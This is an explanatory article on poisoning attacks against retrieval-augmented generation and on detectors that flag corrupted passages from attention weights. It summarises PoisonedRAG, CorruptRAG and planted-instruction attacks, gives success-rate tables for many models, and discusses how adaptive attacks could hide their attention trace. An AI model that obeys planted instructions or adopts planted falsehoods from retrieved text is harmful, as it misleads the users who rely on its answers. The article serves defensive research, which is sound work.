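# Detecting corrupted retrieved passages in retrieval-augmented generation from attention statistics

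## What does a corrupted passage do to a language model's answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages fetched from a collection of texts along with each question it has to answer. The passages can contain facts newer than the model's training data, and an operator can update the collection without retraining the model. Google's AI Overviews, Bing's chat search and Perplexity all work this way. However, RAG also gives the people who write the passages influence over the answers. An attacker who plants one false or hostile passage in the collection can sometimes decide what the model replies. Some proposed defences look for such a passage using the model's attention weights, numbers the model already computes as it writes, which measure how much each piece of the answer draws on each piece of the input.

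A bad source can do this damage without an attacker. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overviews, asked about cheese not sticking to pizza, suggested adding glue to the sauce. The retrieved text included a joke comment from Reddit, and the answer repeated it as advice.

### The path from question to answer

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a filter based on attention weights, includes the question of how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família, Barcelona's unfinished church, are now complete. The question comes from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news, and the correct answer at the time was 5.

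A RAG system starts from a corpus, such as Wikipedia cut into short passages or the results of a web search. A retriever converts the question and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on the same subject should have similar vectors. The retriever then scores each passage by its similarity to the question, often using the dot product of their vectors, and keeps the k highest-scoring passages as the retrieved set. Choudhary and colleagues use k = 10; many other experiments use k = 5.

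The system next joins an instruction, the k passages and the question into one string of text, the prompt. In symbols, with I for the instruction, z₁ to z_k for the passages and q for the question,

answer = LLM(I ⊕ z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ z_k ⊕ q),

where ⊕ means that one text follows another. The language model continues this string, and the continuation is the answer. No step of this standard pipeline checks whether a passage is true. The retriever scores each passage by its resemblance to the question, separately from all the others, and a false passage on the right subject resembles the question just as well as a true one. It may resemble it better.

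The Sagrada Família case is an example. One of the clean retrieved passages, a news text about the completion date, mentions six central towers "of which five have already been started", which is rather indirect evidence for a question about completed towers. The planted passage states plainly, twice, that 3 of the 6 planned towers are finished. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, answered 3.

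### Tokens, heads and attention weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that work in parallel. The heads move information between tokens. When the model is about to write the number of towers, each head computes an attention weight for every earlier token and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

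The computation has two steps. The head gives every available token j a match score s_j, which is the scaled dot product of two learned vectors, one belonging to the current position and one to token j. It then converts the scores into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m).

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. As an invented example, suppose the head can attend to only three tokens: "five" from a clean passage, with a score of 1; "3" from the planted passage, with a score of 2; and "towers", with a score of 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, so the weights are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Two thirds of what this head passes on would come from the planted "3". Because the weights must sum to 1, a larger weight on the planted token leaves less for the others.

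Attention weights differ from head to head. The smallest version of Llama 2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens, which a detector has to condense. In the Sagrada Família run, Choudhary and colleagues found unusually high weights on a few tokens of the planted passage, including "3".

### What the attacker has to achieve

The standard attack in this literature comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. They derive two conditions that a corrupted passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must score high enough to enter the retrieved set. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the target answer, the wrong answer that the attacker has chosen, once it is there. The chance of a successful attack with one passage is therefore roughly a product:

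P(target answer) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(target answer | retrieved).

If the retriever returns the corrupted passage half the time and the model gives the target answer in 24% of those cases, the attack works 12% of the time.

Zou and colleagues tested the two conditions by comparing their attack, PoisonedRAG, with others that meet only one. They planted five passages per question in the corpus of Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions that people typed into Google, and let the retriever choose five passages out of 2.7 million. Passages that merely restated the question were always retrieved but produced the target answer for 3% of questions. Strings of random characters tuned to the retriever did so for 1%. When an attack was tuned only to the language model, the retriever never selected its passages, and the success rate was 2%. PoisonedRAG, whose passages combine material for the retriever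 with a false account written by a language model, succeeded for 97% of questions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports the same dependence for planted instructions, which had a success rate of zero without the component that got them retrieved.

A large corpus gives no protection by itself, because the retriever discards nearly all of it. When Zou and colleagues repeated the NQ attack against a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, it still succeeded for 95% of the questions.

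The generation condition allows two different kinds of text, and a detector based on attention has to deal with both. In content poisoning, which PoisonedRAG uses, the passage contains a falsehood that reads like ordinary information, such as the claim about three finished towers. The model uses it as it would any other evidence. In instruction poisoning, the passage contains an order telling the model how to reply to a certain question. This works because the operator's instruction and the attacker's order reach the model in a single string of text, and models trained to follow instructions may follow either. A human reader would notice a planted order more readily than a planted falsehood, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught such orders with few false alarms.

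### What the attacker may and may not do

Success rates mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. Choudhary and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model, the retriever and the corpus. The attacker can add passages but cannot edit or delete existing ones, and can control at most ⌊ε·k⌋ of the k retrieved passages, where ε is the corruption fraction and the brackets mean rounding down. Their main experiments use k = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the attacker controls at most one passage.

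They also require ε to stay below one half. If six of ten passages put the number of finished towers at 3, nothing inside the retrieved set can show that the other four are right, and a defender would need an outside source of truth. Any detector built on this model also relies on the assumptions that the clean passages agree on the correct answer, with at least two of them supporting it, and that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer rather than a change of style or a leak of private data.

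A small minority of corrupted passages seems realistic, because filling most of the results for a popular web search would be much harder than placing one passage among them. Zou and colleagues mention edits to Wikipedia, fake news posts, hostile websites and insiders with access to a company's files as possible routes, and they cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Their well-known 97% result comes from a different situation, in which they planted five passages for a system that retrieves five, and about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. Their attacker knows less than the one Choudhary and colleagues assume, since it can neither see the corpus nor query the language model, but it supplies almost all the retrieved text that the language model receives.

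### How often one passage in ten succeeds

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions for which the answer contains the target. Choudhary and colleagues measured it for an undefended system by inserting one corrupted passage at a random position in a retrieved set of ten. Their rates describe only the generation condition, because the corrupted passage did not have to be retrieved. Each cell below gives the ASR in per cent, first for a planted instruction and then for a PoisonedRAG passage.

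| Model | RealtimeQA, multiple choice (Google) | RealtimeQA (Google) | NQ (Google) | HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | NQ (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.0 / 27.6 | 88.2 / 17.2 | 73.2 / 5.8 | 90.2 / 65.6 | 85.6 / 48.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.0 / 30.0 | 26.6 / 23.4 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 69.0 / 75.0 | 55.8 / 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 / 19.2 | 14.0 / 29.4 | 22.4 / 10.8 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 2.6 / 9.6 | 49.6 / 17.0 | 33.0 / 7.3 | – | – |
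| GPT-4o | 19.6 / 25.0 | 33.4 / 26.6 | 33.0 / 5.2 | 78.8 / 58.4 | 69.4 / 34.6 |

The rates range from 2.6% to 88.2% with passages from Google Search and from 34.6% to 90.2% with passages from Wikipedia. But half of the thirty Google rates are below 24%, and only three exceed 50%, all from Llama 2 with a planted instruction. Each rate is based on 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

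Part of the variation depends on the model. Llama 2 followed planted instructions far more often than it adopted planted falsehoods, while Llama 3.1 was, if anything, more prone to the falsehoods on RealtimeQA. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested planted instructions on eleven models and found that those trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than their counterparts without that training, which is consistent with the Llama 2 results.

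The other nine passages probably matter at least as much. On NQ, PoisonedRAG passages succeeded against GPT-4o for 5.2% of questions when the clean passages came from Google and for 34.6% when they came from Wikipedia. Against Mistral, the rates were 9.2% and 50.4%. The two sets of questions may differ, so the comparison is not controlled. The rates are probably lower with Google because a search engine returns several passages with the correct answer, while a retriever working on Wikipedia may find one or none. The problem is worse on HotpotQA because its questions require facts from more than one passage, while the corrupted passage supplies a complete answer on its own.

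*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that PoisonedRAG is effective only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. That seems too strong. A single PoisonedRAG passage lowered Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 72% to 50%, and the model could hardly have answered these news questions from memory, so at least some of the retrieved sets must have contained the right answer. The balance of planted and clean passages does matter, though. Zou and colleagues also saw the attack success rate rise with the number of planted passages in the retrieved set and fall as more clean ones were retrieved.

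An attack can make a model less accurate even when its attack success rate (ASR) is low. The distilled DeepSeek model had the lowest ASR in the table, 2.6%, on multiple-choice questions. The planted instruction rarely produced the target answer, but accuracy still fell from 37% without an attack (clean accuracy) to 26% under attack (robust accuracy). On the open version of RealtimeQA, the same model gave the target answer in 49.6% of cases, so the answer format can also change the ASR substantially.

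ASR can also overstate an attack's success, because a program usually computes it by searching the answer for the target. An answer such as "five, although one source claims 3" would count as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured this effect with Llama 3 8B and one planted passage among five. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 answers contained the target, but a second language model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed it, with 9 more uncertain. On NQ, 64 answers contained the target and 42 endorsed it. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that string matching came within a few points of human judgement in most cases. However, their retrieved sets were almost entirely corrupted, and a model with no clean passages has little reason to mention a claim only to dispute it. When one passage in ten is corrupted, the published rates are better read as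 upper estimates of how often the model adopts the falsehood.

### Newer models

The models in the table are small or old by the standards of 2026. Four have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested several newer systems with one planted passage among five and no defence, using only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The cells give the ASR in per cent on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, a set of questions put to the Bing search engine. CorruptRAG is a content attack that presents the wrong answer as a recent update.

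| Model | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68 / 73 / 61 | 77 / 85 / 70 | 50 / 57 / 41 |
| GPT-4o | 33 / 44 / 25 | 44 / 57 / 36 | 41 / 59 / 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 / 55 / 37 | 83 / 82 / 66 | 84 / 90 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 / 66 / 40 | 82 / 91 / 80 | 92 / 99 / 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 46 / 30 | 76 / 91 / 69 | 54 / 57 / 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 / 46 / 35 | 60 / 49 / 46 | 34 / 35 / 43 |

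These rates can't be compared directly with those in the previous table, because here the attacker controls a fifth of the retrieved set rather than a tenth. Like the earlier rates, they are based on string matching. The newer models do somewhat better than Mistral against PoisonedRAG. They show no general improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5.2 followed planted instructions more often than any other model listed. The false update worked on GPT-5.5 for 91% of the HotpotQA questions. RAG is meant to make a model prefer fresh documents to its own memory, and CorruptRAG exploits that preference.

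Two other measurements from 2026 suggest that the differences between developers are real, though neither used the same task. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports attack success rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, but it used only 15 scenarios and an attack that needs two planted documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injected text in documents that a model uses to prepare compliance records. The mean success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. For GPT-4o it was 55.8%, but attempts to override the model's instructions worked in 30% of trials, while falsified content worked in all of them. GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern, with higher success rates for planted instructions than for PoisonedRAG, so a model's resistance to planted instructions does not reliably predict its resistance to planted falsehoods.

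## Why would a corrupted passage draw more attention than the others?

Choudhary and colleagues base their filter on an argument about influence. An attacker who controls one passage in ten has to make the model disregard the other nine. That one passage must therefore have an unusually large effect on the answer, and the effect should show up in the attention weights. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

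- Most of the retrieved passages support the correct answer.
- The model gives the attacker's target answer instead.
- The few passages that support the target answer therefore outweighed all the others.
- Attention weights reflect how strongly each passage influenced the answer.
- Without an attack, the passages share the attention fairly evenly.

If all of this holds, a successful attack concentrates an unusual amount of attention on the corrupted passage. The argument depends on attention being shared evenly among the passages in a clean retrieved set. If one passage often dominated clean sets too, a dominant passage would be weak evidence of an attack.

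### Do the clean passages agree?

Choudhary and colleagues assume that the clean passages agree on the correct answer. A model's accuracy without an attack gives a rough check on this assumption. With passages from Google, Mistral answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions and 62% of the NQ questions correctly, and Llama 2 answered 61% and 59%. These rates are only loosely related to what the passages contain, because a model can fail on good passages and can answer some NQ questions from memory. Still, they suggest that the clean passages often don't agree on the correct answer.

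The assumption is weakest for HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. Choudhary and colleagues report that a model given any one of the passages alone replies that it doesn't know. The planted passage may still draw most of the attention because it is the only one that contains an answer, but a clean passage would presumably do the same if it were the only one with the correct answer.

### Did one passage outweigh the rest?

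*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a piece of text as influential if the model would be much less likely to give the same answer without it. By this standard, a single corrupted passage can be very influential. When Choudhary and colleagues planted one instruction, Llama 2's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 61% to 5.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 52.4%, so for most questions the planted instruction did not outweigh the rest of the context, and the argument from influence covers only the attacks that succeed.

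For a single question, one can measure influence by leaving out each passage in turn:

influence of passage i = |P(answer | all k passages) − P(answer | all passages except i)|.

Suppose the probability of the answer "3" is 0.90 with all ten passages, 0.10 without the planted passage, and 0.92 without one of the clean passages. The planted passage then has an influence of 0.80, and the clean one has an influence of 0.02.

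This test requires an extra run of the model for every passage. Asking the model which passage mattered most takes less computation but is unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared such replies with leave-one-out results on 200 questions, and Llama 3.1 70B named the right passage for only 26%. Attention weights are an attractive substitute because the model has already computed them.

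### Corrupted passages can make a model more confident

One might expect a model to hesitate when its passages contradict each other. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found the opposite. They gave Llama 3.1 8B five passages per question and replaced two of them with PoisonedRAG passages in the corrupted condition. The questions came from 2Wiki, which, like HotpotQA, requires facts from several passages. For each question they sampled ten answers and measured the model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens it wrote:

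P_mean = (1/T) Σ_t P(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, X),

where y_t is the t-th of the T answer tokens and X is the retrieved text. With corrupted passages, the average probability was higher and varied less between questions. The ten sampled answers were also more alike. Ren and colleagues call this "blind confidence".

Many methods for catching false answers assume that a model assigns lower probabilities to its mistakes, or that its answers vary more from sample to sample when it is wrong. The finding implies that such methods could pass the corrupted answers and flag clean ones. It also fits the claim that the planted passages outweigh the others, because a model influenced about equally by both sides should sometimes have given each answer.

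The reason for this confidence is less certain. Ren and colleagues attribute it to the optimisation of attack texts to make the target answer likely, but PoisonedRAG does not tune its false accounts on the target model's probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the planted passages state an answer outright, while the clean 2Wiki passages require the model to combine several facts. If so, a clean passage that stated the correct answer equally plainly would make the model just as confident. Ren and colleagues report no such comparison.

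### Which tokens draw the attention?

Earlier work on reducing language models' memory use found that a small subset of the input tokens receives most of the attention during generation. Choudhary and colleagues call these tokens heavy hitters, a term they take from that work. When a retrieved set contains a corrupted passage, they expect the heavy hitters to be in that passage, because the words of the target answer occur there and rarely anywhere else.

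Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. While the model wrote its reply, one attention head in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the report that the model had to compare. Two other heads put their highest weights on unrelated parts of the text. Some heads seem to fetch the material for the answer, so if that material is false, they will put high weights on the false text.

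The Sagrada Família run has the same pattern. Choudhary and colleagues found that single tokens of the planted passage, such as "3", "of" and "6", drew more attention than many entire clean passages. Among the clean passages, the news text that mentions five towers already started drew the most attention.

They also measured the most attended token in each passage across all successful attacks, averaging over planted instructions and PoisonedRAG passages:

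| Questions | Mistral 7B, clean passage | Mistral 7B, corrupted passage | Llama 2, clean passage | Llama 2, corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 0.37 | 1.65 | 0.67 | 2.10 |
| RealtimeQA | 0.66 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 2.50 |
| NQ | 1.26 | 3.30 | 0.71 | 2.68 |

The top token of a corrupted passage received between 2.6 and 6 times as much attention as the top token of a clean one. The attention figures are probably percentages of all the attention paid to the retrieved set, the unit Choudhary and colleagues use for whole passages. Clean passages have about 190 characters, or perhaps 50 tokens, so ten of them contain about 500 tokens and an equal share would be 0.2% per token. If the figures are such percentages, a token with 3.41% has about 17 times its equal share.

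These averages have no measure of spread, so they don't show how often the two kinds of passage overlap in attention. They also leave out failed attacks. The PoisonedRAG passages were about twice as long as the clean ones, because Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text within each passage to simulate a strong attacker. A longer passage has more chances to contain a highly attended token, though this seems unlikely to account for a fivefold difference.

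The tokens that receive the most attention are not always answer words. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) introduced *AttnTrace*, a method for tracing a wrong answer back to the text that caused it, and found that attention within a text often concentrates on punctuation such as full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect the information in a sentence. This is plausible because each layer of the model mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. By the upper layers, the full stop after a false sentence may represent much of the false claim.

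The concentration should be clearest when there is only one corrupted passage. Suppose m tokens from several planted passages have the same match score s. Each then receives the weight

a = exp(s) / (m·exp(s) + the exponentials of all other tokens) ≤ 1/m,

so two such tokens can have at most half the attention each, and five at most a fifth. Wang and colleagues prove a more general bound for tokens that are similar without being identical. They also tested the effect on HotpotQA by exchanging clean texts for planted ones while keeping the total length fixed. The highest weight on any planted token fell steadily as the number of planted texts grew.

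### Does attention explain an answer?

The step from influence to attention is the most disputed part of the argument, and researchers have debated it since before today's language models existed.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explained a model's output, the most attended words should also be the most important by other measures, and changing the attention weights should change the output. They tested both predictions on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with an attention layer added. For the first prediction, they ranked words by attention and by leave-one-out influence, which is how much the output changes when a word is removed. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged about 0.3 on film reviews and 0.16 on questions about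 CNN news articles.

Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would produce the same output. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste". They constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, and the network's score for the review stayed at 0.01, strongly negative. Serrano and Smith obtained a related result the same year, which *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises. When they set the highest attention weight to zero, the prediction often stayed the same, though the highest weights generally affected the output more than the lowest ones.

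Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights afterwards creates a combination that training never produced. They also argued that several explanations can be valid at once, so an alternative set of weights does not make the original one meaningless.

To support this, they trained a second network to give nearly the same predictions as the first while attending to different words. They then gave each network's attention weights to a simpler model that considers every word without its context. On film reviews, the simpler model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which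 words mattered. But on one of the four datasets, hospital records of anaemia patients, the second network's weights did just as well as the original ones.

But Wiegreffe and Pinter did not contest that attention agrees only weakly with leave-one-out influence, and they called the experiments showing this convincing. This point matters more than the rest of the dispute for detecting corrupted passages, because the argument is about leave-one-out influence.

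Results from 2019 may not apply to current language models, which have hundreds of attention heads or more and depend on them throughout. Cohen-Wang and colleagues revisited the question with such models, noting that averaging attention over all heads had identified influential text accurately for some models and very inaccurately for others. They therefore removed random parts of the input, recorded how the probability of the answer changed, and used these changes to learn how much to rely on each head. The resulting scores were about as reliable as those from methods that need many removals for every new answer. Attention weights thus contain a good deal of information about influence, but a plain average can obscure the information from the useful heads. Choudhary and colleagues use the plain average over all heads and layers, mainly because it is simple and stable.

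Wang and colleagues also found the plain average inadequate, and improved it by counting only the most attended tokens and repeating the measurement on random subsets of the texts. On HotpotQA, 95% of the texts their method picked were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM, which relies on removing texts. Their task is easier than detection because they start from an answer known to be wrong, but the result suggests that attention can be used to find the corrupted passage.

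The doubts have not gone away. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026), a work on how generative search engines use their sources, describes attention as an unreliable proxy for the use of evidence, and cites a line of earlier research for this. *Warranted Attention* (2026) gives a reason that follows from the way a head works. The head multiplies each token's weight α_j by a value vector v_j, which holds the information to be passed on, and adds up the products:

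h = Σ_j α_j v_j.

Token j contributes α_j v_j, so its contribution depends on its value vector v_j as well as its attention weight α_j. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05 would contribute a vector of length 0.04. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 would contribute a vector of length 0.2, which is five times as long. A large contribution may push the answer in either direction, depending on the later layers.

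Ren and colleagues built a detector that uses how attention is distributed across tokens and passages. It worked best on successful attacks, but it still worked well on attacks that failed to produce the target answer. This means that a passage can attract attention without determining the answer. Part of the signal may come simply from how closely the passage matches the question.

Choudhary and colleagues reply to the general objection with a smaller claim. They use attention as an easily computed proxy, not as a measure of a passage's causal influence, because attacks designed without regard to attention tend to leave a trace in it. A detector can use that trace just as a doctor can use a symptom to help diagnose a disease that the symptom did not cause. However, although a successful attack on a well-supported answer needs an influential passage, the argument does not guarantee that averaged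 attention weights will reveal it. Choudhary and colleagues' adaptive attacks, optimised to keep attention even, could partly suppress the trace.

### How evenly do clean passages share attention?

Choudhary and colleagues report that, averaged over many questions, clean passages receive nearly equal attention whatever their position in the prompt. Ren and colleagues also describe the attention in clean retrieved sets as relatively even. However, the averages for each position would be nearly equal even if one passage dominated the attention in every retrieved set, as long as its position varied at random.

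*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found a much sharper division in individual cases without an attack. Relevant passages had a high influence on the answer, while irrelevant ones had influence scores around 1/k or lower (0.1 for ten passages). The paper measured influence rather than attention, but if attention tracks influence, it should have been uneven in those retrieved sets too. Attention would then be unlikely to be even in any clean retrieved set unless most of the passages were relevant.

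The filter's errors suggest that attention is uneven in many clean sets. At its usual setting, the filter removed at least one passage from between 9% and 36% of them, depending on the model and the questions. Any threshold will produce some false alarms, but the rate was highest on NQ for both models tested.

### Position, length and attention sinks

Position is one of several factors unrelated to truth or relevance that also affect how much attention a passage receives. Models tend to attend slightly more to text near the end of the prompt, close to where they start writing, which can make a harmless last passage look suspicious. This recency effect can't explain the main pattern, though, because Choudhary and colleagues found that a corrupted passage drew unusually high attention in every position. They reduce the recency effect by reordering the passages according to their attention before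 applying the filter.

A passage's total attention is a sum over its tokens, so a long passage can receive more than a short one even if it contains nothing useful. Detectors correct for this by counting only the most attended tokens or by dividing by the passage's length.

Attention sinks also influence where attention goes. These are tokens that attract a great deal of attention but contribute little to the output, such as the first token of the prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, mentions a criterion that counts a token as a sink if it receives about 1,000 times the average attention. Sinks arise at least partly because a head's weights have to sum to 1. Even when no token is useful to the head, the attention must go somewhere, and it has little effect on the output if it goes to a token with a small value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*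 (2024) found sinks even in small models and with random tokens as input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they limit how much the heads mix information between tokens, which keeps the tokens' representations distinct.

The first token normally lies outside the retrieved passages, so a score that compares the passages only with one another ignores it. This avoids the largest distortion but also discards information about how much attention the passages receive in total. *AttnComp* (2025) measured the attention on the first token in 16 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions from HotpotQA and PopQA. This attention stayed fairly stable when passages ranked 41 to 60 by the retriever replaced the top 20, but rose substantially with randomly chosen passages. A model given useless passages therefore seems to attend less to all of them. One passage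 could then receive a large share of the attention on the passages even though the total is very small, and a score that only compares passages would not show this.

Sinks also occur inside passages. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found them at full stops, colons and line breaks, particularly in the middle layers. Some of these may be the same punctuation marks that Wang and colleagues believe carry the content of a sentence. A high weight alone does not show whether a token summarises a falsehood or contributes almost nothing, so a clean passage with many short sentences or line breaks could gain attention merely from its punctuation.

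## How are attention weights turned into a detection score?

A language model computes too many attention weights for a person to inspect directly. A prompt with ten short passages, an instruction and a question might contain 700 tokens. If Llama 2 7B writes a five-token answer, its 1,024 heads compute about 3.6 million weights between the answer and the prompt. A detector has to reduce these weights to one score that differs between clean and corrupted sets of retrieved passages.

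Choudhary and colleagues turn attention weights into a detection score by taking an average, a sum, a percentage and finally a variance, without any training. For their detector, D-SCAN (Document-level Signal Collapse Analysis), Ren and colleagues compute several attention statistics and train a classifier to combine them.

### Averaging over heads and layers

Choudhary and colleagues first average the weights over all N layers and all H heads in each layer:

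A[i, j] = (1/(N·H)) Σ_n Σ_h a⁽ⁿ'ʰ⁾[i, j].

Here a⁽ⁿ'ʰ⁾[i, j] is the weight that head h of layer n puts on input token j while the model writes answer token i. The result is a matrix A with one row per answer token and one column per input token. In the example above, it has 5 × 700 = 3,500 entries.

A defender can take a plain average across all heads without finding out which ones matter, but averaging can dilute the signal when only a few heads retrieve the answer.

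Suppose the ten passages contain 500 tokens, and 1,016 of the 1,024 heads give each of these tokens a weight of 0.001. The other eight heads put a weight of 0.5 on the planted "3" and 0.001 on each of the other 499 tokens. In those eight heads, "3" draws 500 times as much attention as any other passage token. In the average, its weight is

(8 × 0.5 + 1,016 × 0.001) / 1,024 ≈ 0.0049,

which is only about five times as much. With a single such head instead of eight, the average would be 0.0015, and the planted token would hardly stand out.

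Cohen-Wang and colleagues' learned weighting of heads is one alternative to the plain average. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) tested two more on the related task of detecting answers that the supplied text does not support. One detector averaged only over selected induction heads, a type of head that attends to earlier input tokens. The researchers used labelled examples to choose how many heads to include, from 1 to 32. The other detector kept up to ten values from each head and compressed them into 64 numbers.

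When each detector used attention alone, the one that kept the heads separate was more accurate in all 12 combinations of test set and model. It also used different statistics and had 64 inputs, compared with the other's seven, so keeping the heads separate may not fully explain its higher accuracy. Still, the result suggests that the differences between heads contain useful information. Both detectors need labelled examples to use this information, whereas the plain average needs no labelled examples.

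### Summing over the answer

The next step adds up each column of the matrix. The total attention that the answer pays to input token j is

c_j = Σ_i A[i, j].

The sum covers the answer the model wrote, right or wrong, so the defender doesn't need to know the correct answer. It also counts every answer token equally. In "The number of completed towers is 3", only "3" depends on the disputed fact, and the model could take the other words from the question.

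Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with the same total attention to the passages. The planted passage receives 60% of this attention from the decisive token but only 10% from each of the other nine, so its share over the whole answer is (60 + 9 × 10)/10 = 15%. Short answers should therefore give a clearer signal than long ones. The signal could be even weaker for models that write out their reasoning first, because hundreds of reasoning tokens could outweigh the few that contain the answer.

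Volodichev and colleagues reduce this dilution by recording the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of a statistic over the answer's tokens. The maximum preserves a peak at a single token but is also more sensitive to noise, and a classifier has to learn how much weight to give it.

### Which tokens of a passage count?

The detector then needs one score for each passage. Choudhary and colleagues add up the totals of the passage's α most attended tokens:

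Score_α(z_t) = Σ_{j ∈ Top_α(z_t)} c_j,

where z_t is the t-th passage and Top_α(z_t) is the set of those tokens. They test α = 5, α = 10 and α = ∞, which means all tokens. Ideally, α would equal the number of heavy hitters in the corrupted passage, which Choudhary and colleagues expect to grow with the length of the target answer. A defender doesn't know the target answer in advance, so in practice α is a guess.

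Ren and colleagues instead count every token and divide by the passage's length. In the same notation, their passage attention density is

Density(z_t) = (1/L_t) Σ_{j ∈ z_t} c_j,

where L_t is the number of tokens in the passage. Their formula has no index for heads or layers, so it leaves open how to combine them.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Nine ordinary clean passages have 50 tokens each. In each passage, five tokens receive a total of 0.8 units of attention and the other 45 receive a total of 0.1, in arbitrary units. The table gives the share of attention that a tenth passage would receive under each method. The calculation assumes that adding text to one passage does not change the attention to other tokens.

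| Tenth passage | All tokens (α = ∞) | Top five tokens (α = 5) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 50 tokens like the others | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Clean but long: 5 tokens at 0.8, 195 at 0.1 | 23.5% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Planted: 5 tokens at 4.0, 45 at 0.1 | 24.3% | 35.7% | 24.3% |
| Planted with filler: 5 tokens at 4.0, 195 at 0.1 | 34.1% | 35.7% | 11.4% |
| Planted, attention spread out: 50 tokens at 0.5 | 24.6% | 6.5% | 24.6% |

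Counting all tokens gives a long but harmless passage almost the same share as the planted one. Counting only the top five tokens makes the planted passage stand out more. But if attention is spread over the whole planted passage, this method makes it look less suspicious than a clean one. Density handles that case well, but an attacker could defeat it by adding filler to the passage.

Choudhary and colleagues state that the score does not depend on a passage's length when α is fixed. This is slightly too strong, because a longer passage has more tokens that could be among the top α. Still, the score is much harder to manipulate with filler than density is.

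They also consider it safe to count all tokens when the passages have similar lengths. That condition holds for their planted instructions, which are about as long as the clean passages on RealtimeQA and shorter on NQ. It does not hold for their PoisonedRAG passages, which average 391 characters on RealtimeQA, compared with 193 for clean ones. If attention were simply proportional to length, such a passage would receive

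391 / (391 + 9 × 193) ≈ 18.4%

of the attention instead of 10%, without having any special influence on the answer.

Their results are consistent with passage length helping detection somewhat. They tested how often a corrupted set had a higher attention variance than its clean counterpart, using four models and three question sets. Against PoisonedRAG, counting all tokens worked best in 10 of the 12 combinations. Against planted instructions, α = 5 or α = 10 worked best in nine, with one tie. Another possible explanation is that the PoisonedRAG passages, which contain the false text twice, have more heavy hitters than a small α can count.

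### From scores to percentages

Choudhary and colleagues next divide each passage's score by the sum of all k scores. This gives the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS), here in per cent:

NPAS(z_t) = 100 · Score_α(z_t) / Σ_i Score_α(z_i).

With α = ∞, a passage's NPAS is its percentage of the total attention from the answer's tokens to the retrieved set. With α = 5 or 10, it is the passage's percentage of the attention to the counted tokens only. The scores of the k passages always add up to 100, so an equal share is 100/k percent, or 10% for ten passages.

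The division makes scores easier to compare across questions and models. An answer with twice as many tokens may have scores about twice as high, but the percentages stay the same if the attention pattern does. Without the division, a defender would need a separate threshold for every answer length.

The disadvantage is that the score no longer reflects the total attention on the passages. A passage's NPAS also depends on the other passages retrieved with it. If a retriever replaces several relevant passages with useless ones, the remaining relevant passages may gain a larger share even though their text hasn't changed.

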